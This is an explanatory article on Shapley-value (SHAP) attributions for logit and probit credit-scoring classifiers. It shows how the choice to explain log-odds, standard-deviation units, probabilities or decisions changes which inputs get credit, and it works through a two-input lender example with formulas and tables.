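# Shapley attributions for probabilistic classifiers: explaining log-odds, standard-deviation units, probabilities or decisions

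## One classifier, several outputs, and how Shapley values divide them

A Shapley attribution explains a single prediction by comparing the model's output for that case with its average output. It divides the difference among the model's inputs, giving each one a positive or negative number. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a fair way to share a group's winnings among its members. In machine learning, the inputs take the place of the members, and a Python package called SHAP has made the method one of the most popular ways to explain a prediction.

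Shapley attributions depend on which of a model's outputs is being divided. A model that predicts house prices leaves little to choose, but a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, usually gives a score, a probability and a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) that the same input can count for an applicant on one scale and against the same applicant on another.

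### Logit and probit models

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender has records of past borrowers, with two facts about each (say income and savings) and a note of whether the borrower repaid. Logit and probit models both start from a weighted sum of the facts:

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$$

The result, $\eta$, is the index. The lender estimates the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ from the old records. The index can be any number, so each model uses a curve to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. The two models differ only in the curve they use.

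A logit model uses the logistic curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Solving for $\eta$ gives $\eta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of repayment, so the index of a logit model is in log-odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one and log-odds of about 1.39.

A probit model uses $p = \Phi(\eta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. We can picture the applicant as repaying if the index $\eta$ plus some unmeasured luck, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is above zero. The index is then the applicant's distance from an even chance, measured in standard deviations of luck.

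Statisticians call a function that connects two such scales a link function. The logistic and normal curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling. Kumar and Chandran approximate the logistic curve at $x$ by $\Phi(x/\sqrt{8/\pi})$, which makes logit coefficients about 1.6 times as large as probit coefficients for the same data. An index of 1 therefore means a 73% chance of repayment in a logit model and an 84% chance in a probit model.

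The lender still has to accept or refuse each applicant, usually by setting a threshold such as a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to an index of 0 in both models. The decision is 1 if the applicant reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Because both curves always rise, a threshold on the index gives the same decisions as the matching threshold on the probability. A bank may well want more than one of these outputs from the same model. In Kumar and Chandran's example, a bank estimates its expected default rate from the probabilities and uses the decisions to accept or reject applications.

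The outputs never rank two borrowers in opposite orders, but they differ in how much a given change counts. In a probit model, raising the index from 0 to 1 adds 34 percentage points to the probability of repayment, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 2. This flattening near probabilities of 0 and 1 is called saturation. The decision is a more extreme case, because it jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else.

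Logit models have the same property in a form that many users find awkward. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) works through a coefficient that multiplies the odds by five for each extra unit of an input. One more unit raises a probability of 10% to about 36%. The same increase in log-odds would raise a probability of 50% to 83%, and one of 90% to just under 98%.

### The Shapley value

Let $M$ be the set of the model's $m$ inputs. For every subset $S$ of them, suppose there is a number $v(S)$ that measures what those inputs achieve by themselves. The rule that supplies these numbers is the value function. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

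$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is the gain from adding input $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. If the inputs are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the inputs added before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. The whole sum is therefore the average gain from adding $i$.

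With two inputs there are only two possible orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]\bigr\}$$

with the same expression for $\phi_2$ after swapping the labels. The first bracket covers the order in which input 1 arrives first, and the second covers the order in which it arrives second.

That leaves the question of what a model achieves with only some of its inputs. A fitted loan model can't run without an income figure. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, get round this with an expected value:

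$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here $f$ is the output being explained, $X$ denotes the inputs of a randomly drawn applicant, and $x_S$ denotes the actual applicant's values for the inputs in $S$. $v(S)$ is the expected output when only those values are known.

The inputs outside $S$ are the uncertain inputs. They are uncertain only in a thought experiment, where the lender reveals the applicant's values one by one and treats each unrevealed value as a random draw from a known distribution. The model actually receives every value, including the applicant's income. This uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay, which the model's probability already includes. Even the yes-or-no decision, which is fixed once both inputs are known, is random while one of them is hidden.

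Analysts often take the distribution from a sample of past cases. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) instead treats every possible value of an input as equally likely, to avoid any prior assumption about which values matter. When inputs depend on each other, the analyst must also choose whether to update the distribution of savings once income is revealed or hold it fixed. The two procedures give the same answer when inputs are independent, as Kumar and Chandran assume. The example below also uses independent inputs.

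Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a small example that shows why the Shapley formula averages over different orders. A model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and here both are. Hiding either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that hides inputs one at a time assigns no importance to either. The Shapley calculation starts with both inputs hidden. If 0 and 1 are equally likely for each, the expected output is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each input adds 1/4 when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed second, an average of 1/8.

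The 3/4 is the baseline, $v(\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the expected output before anyone knows anything about the case. The two attributions of 1/8 make up exactly the distance from the baseline to the output of 1. This always happens:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i$$

This property is called efficiency, though Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy. It holds because, in any one order, each gain starts where the last one ended, so the gains add up to the full distance. That total is the same in every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. Efficiency also means that the attributions are in the same unit as the output, which is probability if the output is a probability, and log-odds or standard deviations if it is an index.

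Shapley proved that only one rule of division satisfies a short list of conditions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list four, the first of which is efficiency. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two inputs that always bring equal gains, and the dummy condition requires zero for an input that never brings any. Additivity requires the attributions for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of their separate attributions. (The entry on the *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics has three conditions, because its version of efficiency already covers dummies.) Shapley's theorem is the main reason people trust the method, but it takes the value function as given. A lender would get one set of attributions for the probability and another for the index, and the theorem doesn't require the two to agree.

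### Which changes of output matter

Some changes of output are harmless. Shapley values are linear in the output, a property that Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, write as

$$\phi_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\,\phi_i(f) + \beta\,\phi_i(g)$$

for any two models $f$ and $g$ and any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a reason to want this: attributions are "a kind of forced linearization of the function", so they ought to preserve whatever linear structure the function already has. The model itself need not be linear. The property is about what happens to the attributions when one combines or rescales outputs, and it holds for a neural network as much as for a weighted sum.

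Replacing an output $f$ with $af + b$ changes every expected value $v(S)$ to $a\,v(S) + b$. The Shapley formula uses only differences between values of $v$, so $b$ cancels and each attribution is multiplied by $a$. The constant $b$ appears only in the baseline, and each input's share of the total attribution stays the same.

Several choices therefore have no effect on the shares. Reporting probabilities as percentages multiplies every attribution by 100. Measuring the index from the lender's threshold instead of from zero changes only the baseline. Explaining the probability of default instead of the probability of repayment replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which flips the sign of every attribution.

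No choice of $a$ and $b$ converts an index into a probability, because the conversion follows an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. The conversion keeps the applicants in order of risk, but it can change the inputs' order of importance. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, in the SHAP package's documentation, demonstrates this with an invented model whose score rises by 1 if input A is above 0 and by 100 if input B is above 1.5. The data are 500 random cases. In the case being explained, A and B are both 0, so neither increase applies and the score is 0.

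Of the 500 cases, 50.6% receive the first bonus and 6% receive the second, so the baseline score is 6.506. Learning A lowers the expected score by 0.506 and learning B lowers it by 6, in either order, so B accounts for 92% of the total. The logistic curve converts the score into a value that can be treated as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 1 becomes 0.731, and any score of 100 or more becomes effectively 1. The baseline is then about 0.640, and the attributions are −0.113 for A and −0.027 for B, so A accounts for 81% of the total.

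The bonuses affect the probability differently from the score. On the score, the second bonus is a hundred times the first. On the probability, the second bonus can add at most 0.5 to a case that started at 0.5, and only 6% of cases get it. The effect of the first bonus is no longer fixed, since it adds 0.231 to the probability of a case without the second bonus and nothing to a case that has it. The gain from learning A therefore depends on what one already knows about B, and the averages differ from those for the score.

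A bonus of 100 in log-odds is unrealistically large and makes the reversal here extreme, but smaller reversals also occur with ordinary models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plots many attributions for both the log-odds and the probability of the same model, and the order of the most important inputs differs between the plots. The paper computes the probability attributions by rescaling the log-odds ones, a shortcut that raises the separate issue of whether to average before or after the conversion.

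### Where the question came from

In the data-science forum question *shap values are explaining the wrong output value*, a SHAP user reported this problem after training a classifier with LightGBM, a library that combines many decision trees, and checking efficiency by hand. The baseline plus the attributions should have equalled the prediction, but they equalled its logit, or log-odds. The user believed the prediction was already in log-odds, so the result made no sense to them. Most likely, the prediction was a probability and the attributions described the corresponding log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so attributions of this kind often add up to a number below 0 or above 1, which can alarm users who expect a probability.

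The software still allows this confusion, though its documentation now warns about it. By default, SHAP's explainer for tree models gives attributions in log-odds for classifiers from LightGBM and XGBoost, a similar library, but in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. Two analysts who fit tree models to the same loan records and keep the default settings could therefore get attributions in different units.

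The different scales had already appeared together in 2010, when Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined classifiers to include both models that output probabilities and models that output only 0 or 1. In one of their examples, a simple model gave a *Titanic* passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. That type of model has a built-in explanation expressed in logarithms. They compared it with their own explanation in probabilities and called the two very similar after allowing for the logarithm, but did not pursue the difference.

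Kumar and Chandran asked whether the Shapley explanation of a model is unique and concluded that it is not, because it varies with the output being explained. They worked with logit and probit models because these are simple enough to allow formulas, whereas most models allow only simulation.

They call logit and probit "linear probability models", which can mislead because that name usually refers to a model in which the probability itself is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a logit or probit model, only the index is linear. *Rethinking Log Odds* explains that a coefficient in the usual linear probability model is the rise in probability from one more unit of the input, whatever the person's starting risk. The index and the probability would be the same number in that model, so there would be no disagreement between them to study.

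### The running example

The sections that follow apply each choice of output to one applicant. The model is a probit with an intercept of 0 and both coefficients equal to 1, so the index is $x_1 + x_2$. The inputs are independent and normal with a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The lender accepts anyone with an index of at least 0, or equivalently a probability of at least 0.5.

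Kumar and Chandran use this model for several of their plots. Its round numbers are less unrealistic than they may seem, because any input that matters can be measured from its average and rescaled so that its coefficient is 1. Its spread then reflects its importance for the index. If the first input is income, a standard deviation of 2 means that differences in income typically move the index twice as far as differences in savings do. The model is a probit for convenience, since with normal inputs its expected probabilities have exact formulas, whereas a logit needs the approximation by the normal curve.

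| Output | Applicant's value | Baseline | Difference to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index (standard-deviation units) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of repayment | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.477 |
| Decision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intercept of 0 puts the average applicant on the threshold. An index of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the average probability is 0.5, and the lender accepts half of all applicants, so the three baselines match. Differences between the attributions therefore can't come from different baselines.

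The applicant's two values are equal and so are their coefficients, but the values can still receive different credit because they leave different amounts of uncertainty about the index. Revealing either value alone moves the expected index from 0 to 1. The index then has a standard deviation of 1 if the lender knows only the first value, and 2 if the lender knows only the second.

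## Attributions in log-odds and standard-deviation units

The index is the easiest output to explain, because its attributions have an exact formula that anyone can work out by hand. When the inputs are independent, each input's attribution is its coefficient times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of input $i$. The formula is the same for logit and probit models, and only the unit differs.

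### Where the formula comes from

With two inputs, the Shapley calculation needs four expected values. Kumar and Chandran write them out for the index:

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\varnothing) &= \beta_0 + \beta_1\mu_1 + \beta_2\mu_2 \\
v(\{1\}) &= \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2\mu_2 \\
v(\{2\}) &= \beta_0 + \beta_1\mu_1 + \beta_2 x_2 \\
v(\{1,2\}) &= \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2
\end{aligned}$$

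The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so each hidden input is replaced by its average. This step relies on the inputs being independent, so that learning an applicant's income leaves the expected savings at $\mu_2$.

Let input 1 be income and input 2 savings. If the lender learns the income first, the expected index moves from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(\{1\})$, a gain of $\beta_1(x_1-\mu_1)$. If the lender learns it second, the expected index moves from $v(\{2\})$ to $v(\{1,2\})$, and the gain is the same. The Shapley value for income is the average of these two gains, so it is also $\beta_1(x_1-\mu_1)$. In the running example the four expected values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so income and savings each get an attribution of 1.

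*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves the formula for any number of inputs. Revealing an input always replaces its average with its actual value, so the gain is the same whichever inputs the lender already knows. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, so the attribution equals that gain. Lundberg and Lee call the result Linear SHAP and note that Štrumbelj and Kononenko found it earlier. The formula needs only one subtraction and one multiplication per input, even for a model with 30 inputs, which has over a billion subsets.

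The formula for an input's attribution doesn't include the other input's value or any variance. The applicant's savings are more unusual than the income, at one standard deviation above average compared with half, but both get an attribution of 1. They would still get 1 each if the standard deviation of income were 20 instead of 2. The formula also doesn't require the inputs to be normally distributed. An input at its average always gets zero, however large its coefficient.

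Seldon's software tutorial *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models* compares the formula with KernelSHAP, a general method that estimates Shapley values for any model. The test model is a logistic regression that sorts wines into three classes by their chemistry. The two methods ranked the inputs by overall importance in the same order, except that flavanoids and alcohol swapped places.

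### What one unit means

In a logit model the attributions are in log-odds, so an attribution of $\phi$ multiplies the odds of repayment by $e^{\phi}$. An attribution of 0.69 doubles the odds, −0.69 halves them, and 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

In a probit model, the unit is one standard deviation of the unobserved error term. *Other Choices of Link*, from Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, gives an example using data on contraceptive use. At the average age, the probit coefficient for wanting no more children is 0.457, which Rodríguez interprets as a rise of almost half a standard deviation in a woman's unobserved motivation to use contraception. A logit model of the same data has a coefficient of 0.758, which means that wanting no more children roughly doubles the odds of using contraception.

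The coefficients differ mainly because the two models measure the index in different units. Multiplying both the index and the luck by ten wouldn't change which applicants repay, so the lender can't infer the scale of either from its records. Each model therefore sets the scale by convention. A probit model gives luck a standard deviation of 1, while a logit model gives it a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81.

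Dividing log-odds by 1.81 therefore matches the standard deviations of the two error terms and turns Rodríguez's 0.758 into 0.417. Kumar and Chandran use a factor of about 1.6, which matches the slopes of the two curves at an index of zero, where the probability changes fastest. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) shows that the logistic curve has a slope of $1/4$ there and the normal curve has a slope of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The ratio of the slopes is $\sqrt{8/\pi}$, and dividing by it turns 0.758 into 0.475. The probit estimate of 0.457 lies between the two conversions.

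The logistic and normal curves never differ by more than 0.02 once their slopes are matched, according to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021). However, no single factor converts exactly between standard-deviation units and log-odds at every probability. In *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, Linacre (1997) compares the two at the same probability and finds that the ratio of log-odds to standard-deviation units is about 1.6 near 50%, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%. A factor of 1.7 minimizes the largest gap between the curves.

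The choice of factor hardly matters for attributions, because multiplying them all by a constant leaves their shares of the total unchanged. In the running example, the attributions of 1 and 1 become 1.6 and 1.6 log-odds with one factor and 1.81 and 1.81 with the other.

This holds only for a constant factor. The applicant's 97.7% chance of repayment corresponds to log-odds of 3.76, which is more than either factor gives. The exact log-odds of a probit model are a slightly curved function of the index, so a lender who wanted to divide them could not use the simple formula. A lender who fitted both models to the same records could also get slightly different shares, because the two sets of estimated coefficients are rarely exactly proportional.

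### Additivity and stability

The main argument for explaining the index is that the model adds up its inputs on this scale. If the inputs are independent, the lender can add the baseline to the attributions for any group of inputs and get the expected index given only those inputs.

Aas and colleagues point out that adding up only some of the attributions for a probability can easily give a total outside the range from 0 to 1. They suggest that treating importance as additive may be more natural in log-odds, but concede that people find log-odds contributions hard to interpret. They conclude that what to decompose is "more a practical than a mathematical question".

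The attributions are also stable. Two applicants with the same income get the same attribution for income, whatever their savings. If an applicant's income changes slightly, the attribution for income changes in proportion and the attribution for savings stays the same. A lender could use one table of attributions for every applicant.

Lenders have long done something similar with scorecards, which assign points to each characteristic and add them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual design, in which each category of a characteristic has a fixed value that the lender multiplies by a logistic regression coefficient. Because these values are fixed, a borrower in the paper's example who uses 85% of the available credit gets the same value for that usage whether they have fifteen years without a missed payment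 or two years with recent late ones, though a credit analyst might well find the second case more worrying.

### Log-odds as weight of evidence

Another argument for log-odds comes from the study of evidence. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed an early version of a measure called the weight of evidence in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose using it to explain classifiers. For evidence $e$ and a hypothesis $h$, the weight is

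$$\ln\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

In one example, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in a patient without it. The fever therefore has a weight of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in favour of flu. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before seeing it plus the weight of the evidence, so the fever doubles the odds of flu whether flu is rare or common.

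Alvarez-Melis and colleagues favor this separation because people often neglect base rates. They also cite older research suggesting that human confidence follows log-odds, although how well people understand attributions in log-odds would need to be tested in experiments. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses the same measure to assess attributions from other methods.

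Attributions in log-odds have a similar form, with a starting value and one number to add for each input. The naive Bayes classifier shows how close the resemblance is. This model treats the inputs as independent within each class, so among repayers, for example, income would say nothing about savings. In the weighted version, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{repay} \mid x)}{P(\text{default} \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{repay})}{P(\text{default})} + \sum_i \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = w_i \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{repay})}{P(x_i \mid \text{default})}$$

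Each $\ell_i$ is the weight of evidence from one input, multiplied by a number $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that can reduce the input's influence. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) derived the Shapley values in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*. The log-odds are again a sum with one term per input, so the argument for the index also applies here, and the attribution is $\phi_i = \ell_i - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$.

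Suppose that 75% of borrowers repay, and that 80% of those who repay have a savings account, compared with 40% of those who default. The account is the only input and $w = 1$. About 70% of all borrowers then have an account, and the average weight of evidence is 0.16.

| Borrower | Probability of repayment | Weight of evidence | Shapley attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a savings account | 86% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
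| Has no savings account | 50% | −1.10 | −1.25 |

The Shapley attributions are lower by 0.16 in both rows, so the gap between the two borrowers is 1.79 in both columns. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, prove the general result for weighted naive Bayes classifiers with two classes. For each input, the Shapley value and the log-odds contribution differ by a constant that is the same for every person. The differences between people are therefore the same in both sets of numbers, and a lender looking for similar applicants would find the same ones with either set.

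The two sets can still explain a single applicant differently. A weight of evidence is zero when a value is equally common among repayers and defaulters, while a Shapley attribution is zero when the weight of evidence equals its average. If most borrowers have evidence in their favour, a value that slightly favours repayment can therefore get a negative attribution. The average differs between inputs, so subtracting it can also change their order of importance. Lemaire and colleagues nevertheless regard the two methods as very close.

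The formula also assumes the lender draws each hidden value from that input's distribution among all borrowers. Inputs that are independent within each class are usually correlated overall, because repayers tend to have both higher incomes and more savings. Drawing each hidden value from its distribution given the known inputs would produce different attributions.

The resemblance is looser outside naive Bayes. The coefficients of a logit model are estimated together, so they need not match the evidence from each input separately. Sudjianto and Burakov's version of weight of evidence requires averaging probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds, which they show generally gives a different result from averaging log-odds.

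### Equal attributions and unequal changes in probability

Log-odds are a good measure of evidence but a poor measure of risk, because the same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in probability. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which new information raises an applicant's probability of default from 10% to 20%. This multiplies the odds by 2.25, an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. The same increase would raise a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.22%. A lender would probably want to know about the first change and could ignore the second, but both have the same attribution.

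Seldon approximates the effect of a small change in an input on the probability as $\beta p(1-p)$ per unit, which shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The effect also shrinks within a single applicant in the running example, where the first unit of the index raises the probability from 50% to 84% and the second raises it from 84% to 97.7%. Income and savings get equal attributions because each contributes one unit, even though whichever is added second raises the probability far less.

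Rare inputs with very large effects cause a related problem. If 5% of applicants in a logit model have a past bankruptcy, and its coefficient is −8, everyone else gets an attribution of +0.4 for not having one. For an applicant who would otherwise have log-odds of 2, a bankruptcy already cuts the probability of repayment from 88% to about 0.2%. Doubling the coefficient to −16 could hardly lower that probability further, but it would double the attribution for the other 95% of applicants to +0.8. This is also how one rare bonus could account for 92% of the score in the SHAP documentation's example.

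A less obvious objection is that the unit depends on what else is in the model. If the lender in the running example had no data on savings, they would become part of the unmeasured luck. The variance of luck would rise from 1 to 2 and its standard deviation from 1 to about 1.41. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, states the general rule: averaging the probit curve over a normal input gives another probit curve with a smaller argument. Here that means

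$$P(\text{repay} \mid x_1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71\,x_1)$$

The coefficient of income falls from 1 to 0.71, and so does the applicant's attribution for income, although income itself has not changed and is independent of savings. In both models, one more unit of income adds about 16 percentage points to the probability of repayment, averaged over all applicants. Logit coefficients shift in a similar way, and Seldon's tutorial warns against comparing them directly between models. Attributions on the index are multiples of the coefficients, so the same warning applies to them.

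### Correlated inputs

In practice, people with higher incomes tend to have more savings. Let the correlation between the two be $\rho$, and suppose the lender updates the expected value of one after learning the other, which is called conditional averaging. With normal inputs that have averages of zero, as in the running example, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x_1] = \rho\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}x_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid x_2] = \rho\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}x_2$$

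The index is still a weighted sum, so the lender can put these averages in place of the hidden values, as Aas and colleagues show. The baseline remains 0 and the full index remains $x_1 + x_2$, but the two values in between change:

$$v(\{1\}) = x_1 + \rho\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}x_1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = x_2 + \rho\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}x_2$$

Averaging the gains over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\left(x_1\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} - x_2\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

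and $\phi_2$ follows by swapping the labels. The variances and the other input's value are both back in the formula. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, derive the version with equal variances and note that an input's attribution is no longer a function of its own value alone.

At $\rho = 0.5$, the applicant's attributions change from 1 each to 0.625 for income and 1.375 for savings. Savings of 1 are a full standard deviation above average, so the expected income given those savings is also 1. The expected index is therefore already 2, and learning the actual income adds nothing. An income of 1 is only half a standard deviation above average, so the expected savings given that income are 0.25, and learning the actual savings adds 0.75.

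The attributions can even change sign. If the same applicant had savings of 3, the lender would expect an income of 3 and an index of 6. The actual income of 1 would then be lower than expected, and its attribution would be −0.375 even though it is above average. The attributions therefore lose the stability that made the index attractive, although the scale is the same.

An input can also get credit when the model doesn't use it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows that if two inputs have standard deviations of 1 and the first has a coefficient of zero, the first still gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_2x_1$. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) left body mass index out of a linear model of five-year mortality, using health survey data on 25,535 people. It still received credit because it was correlated with other inputs such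 as waist circumference.

Interventional averaging instead keeps the distribution of the hidden inputs fixed. Each attribution is then $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ again, so the applicant's two attributions are 1 and 1. Rozenfeld prefers this method because conditional averaging treats a correlation as if income caused savings or savings caused income, depending on which input is revealed first. The usual objection to interventional averaging is that it can create impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence.

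Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by their attributions. They then replaced as many as ten inputs with their averages, one at a time, and measured the fall in the log-odds of default. The interventional ranking produced much larger falls. That result is almost guaranteed in a logit model, because replacing an input with its average changes the log-odds by exactly that input's interventional attribution. The test still shows which version is useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's score.

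The goal of a second experiment was to learn about the world instead of the model. It used real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional averaging did. It can give credit to a gene whose coefficient is zero, which helped here because such a gene could still be one of the 40.

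## Attributions in probability

In the running example, income and savings each get an attribution of 1 on the index. If the lender explains the probability of repayment instead, income gets 0.282 and savings get 0.195. These two values differ only because the inputs have different spreads.

### The expected probability

The lender needs to know the expected probability when some inputs are hidden. Filling in their averages isn't enough, because the probability is a curved function of the index. With normal inputs, though, the rule for averaging a probit curve gives an exact formula. If $Z$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

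$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(Z)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

This holds because an applicant repays if the index plus a standard normal luck term is above zero. When part of the index is hidden, the index is a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Adding luck gives another normal variable, with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, and the right-hand side is the probability that this sum is above zero. The proof in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* is much the same.

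Applying the formula to the applicant gives four expected probabilities:

| What the lender knows | Expected index | Variance of the index | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | $\Phi(0/\sqrt{6}) = 0.500$ |
| Income only | 1 | 1 | $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.760$ |
| Savings only | 1 | 4 | $\Phi(1/\sqrt{5}) = 0.673$ |
| Both | 2 | 0 | $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ |

Income adds 0.260 if the lender learns it first and 0.305 if the lender learns it second, for an average of 0.282. Savings add 0.173 if learned first and 0.217 if learned second, for an average of 0.195. The two attributions sum to 0.477, the difference between the baseline and the applicant's probability.

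A logit model has no exact formula of this kind. Kumar and Chandran replace the logistic curve with the rescaled normal curve, which leads to

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-Z}}\right] \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{8}{\pi} \approx 2.55$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the probit formula, so $\lambda$ corresponds to the variance of luck. If the lender fitted a logit model to the same records, the coefficients would be about 1.6 instead of 1. The numerator and the square root would both grow by that factor, so the attributions would still be 0.282 and 0.195.

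The approximation is slightly off at high probabilities, giving this applicant 0.977 where the logistic curve gives 0.961. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* recommends converting the result back to a logistic curve with argument $\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}$. This version is exact when nothing is hidden. The attributions are then 0.272 and 0.188, and income's share of the total is still 59%.

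The probit formula also works for correlated inputs if they are jointly normal, because the distribution of one input given the other is then also normal. With a correlation of 0.5 and conditional averaging, the attribution is 0.232 for income and 0.245 for savings. On the index, with the same correlation, the attribution for savings was more than twice that for income.

### Why income gets more credit than savings

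With two inputs, the difference between the attributions is $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, because the other terms in the Shapley formula cancel. Income therefore gets more credit than savings because the expected probability is 0.760 when only income is known and 0.673 when only savings are known.

Either fact alone raises the expected index to 1, but a very low index is more likely when the lender knows only the savings. About 7% of applicants have an income at least 3 below average, which would bring this applicant's index down to −2 or lower. Only about 0.1% have savings that far below average. Very high incomes are as common as very low ones, but they raise the probability less than very low incomes reduce it, because the probability is already fairly high and has little room to rise.

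Kumar and Chandran distinguish how learning an input's value changes the expected index from how it reduces uncertainty about the index. Attributions on the index reflect only the change in the expected index, whereas attributions in probability reflect both effects.

The formula makes it possible to measure the two effects separately. Suppose the lender learns the income first. Raising the expected index from 0 to 1 while leaving its variance at 5 would raise the probability from 0.5 to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{6})$, or 0.658. Cutting the variance from 5 to 1 then raises it to 0.760. Doing this for both inputs and averaging over the two orders gives the following split:

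| Part of the attribution | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the expected index | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Less uncertainty | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| Total | 0.282 | 0.195 |

Income's whole advantage comes from the second row. The split is somewhat arbitrary, because one could equally remove the uncertainty first and then shift the expected index. Income's uncertainty part would still be larger in that case, at 0.084 compared with 0.041.

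The attributions depend on the spread of income, even if the applicant and the model stay the same. If the standard deviation of income were 20 instead of 2, the applicant's attributions would be 0.359 for income and 0.118 for savings.

### Positive attributions for below-average values

Learning an input's value removes uncertainty, which moves the expected probability away from 0.5, towards the outcome the expected index favours. If most applicants are likely to repay, this tends to raise the expected probability of repayment, and the increase can outweigh the effect of a slightly bad value.

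Suppose the intercept is 1 instead of 0, and an applicant has an income 0.2 below average and exactly average savings. The index attributions are −0.2 for income and 0 for savings. The four expected probabilities are 0.658 with nothing known, 0.714 with income, 0.673 with savings and 0.788 with both, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.714-0.658)+(0.788-0.673)\bigr] \approx +0.086$$

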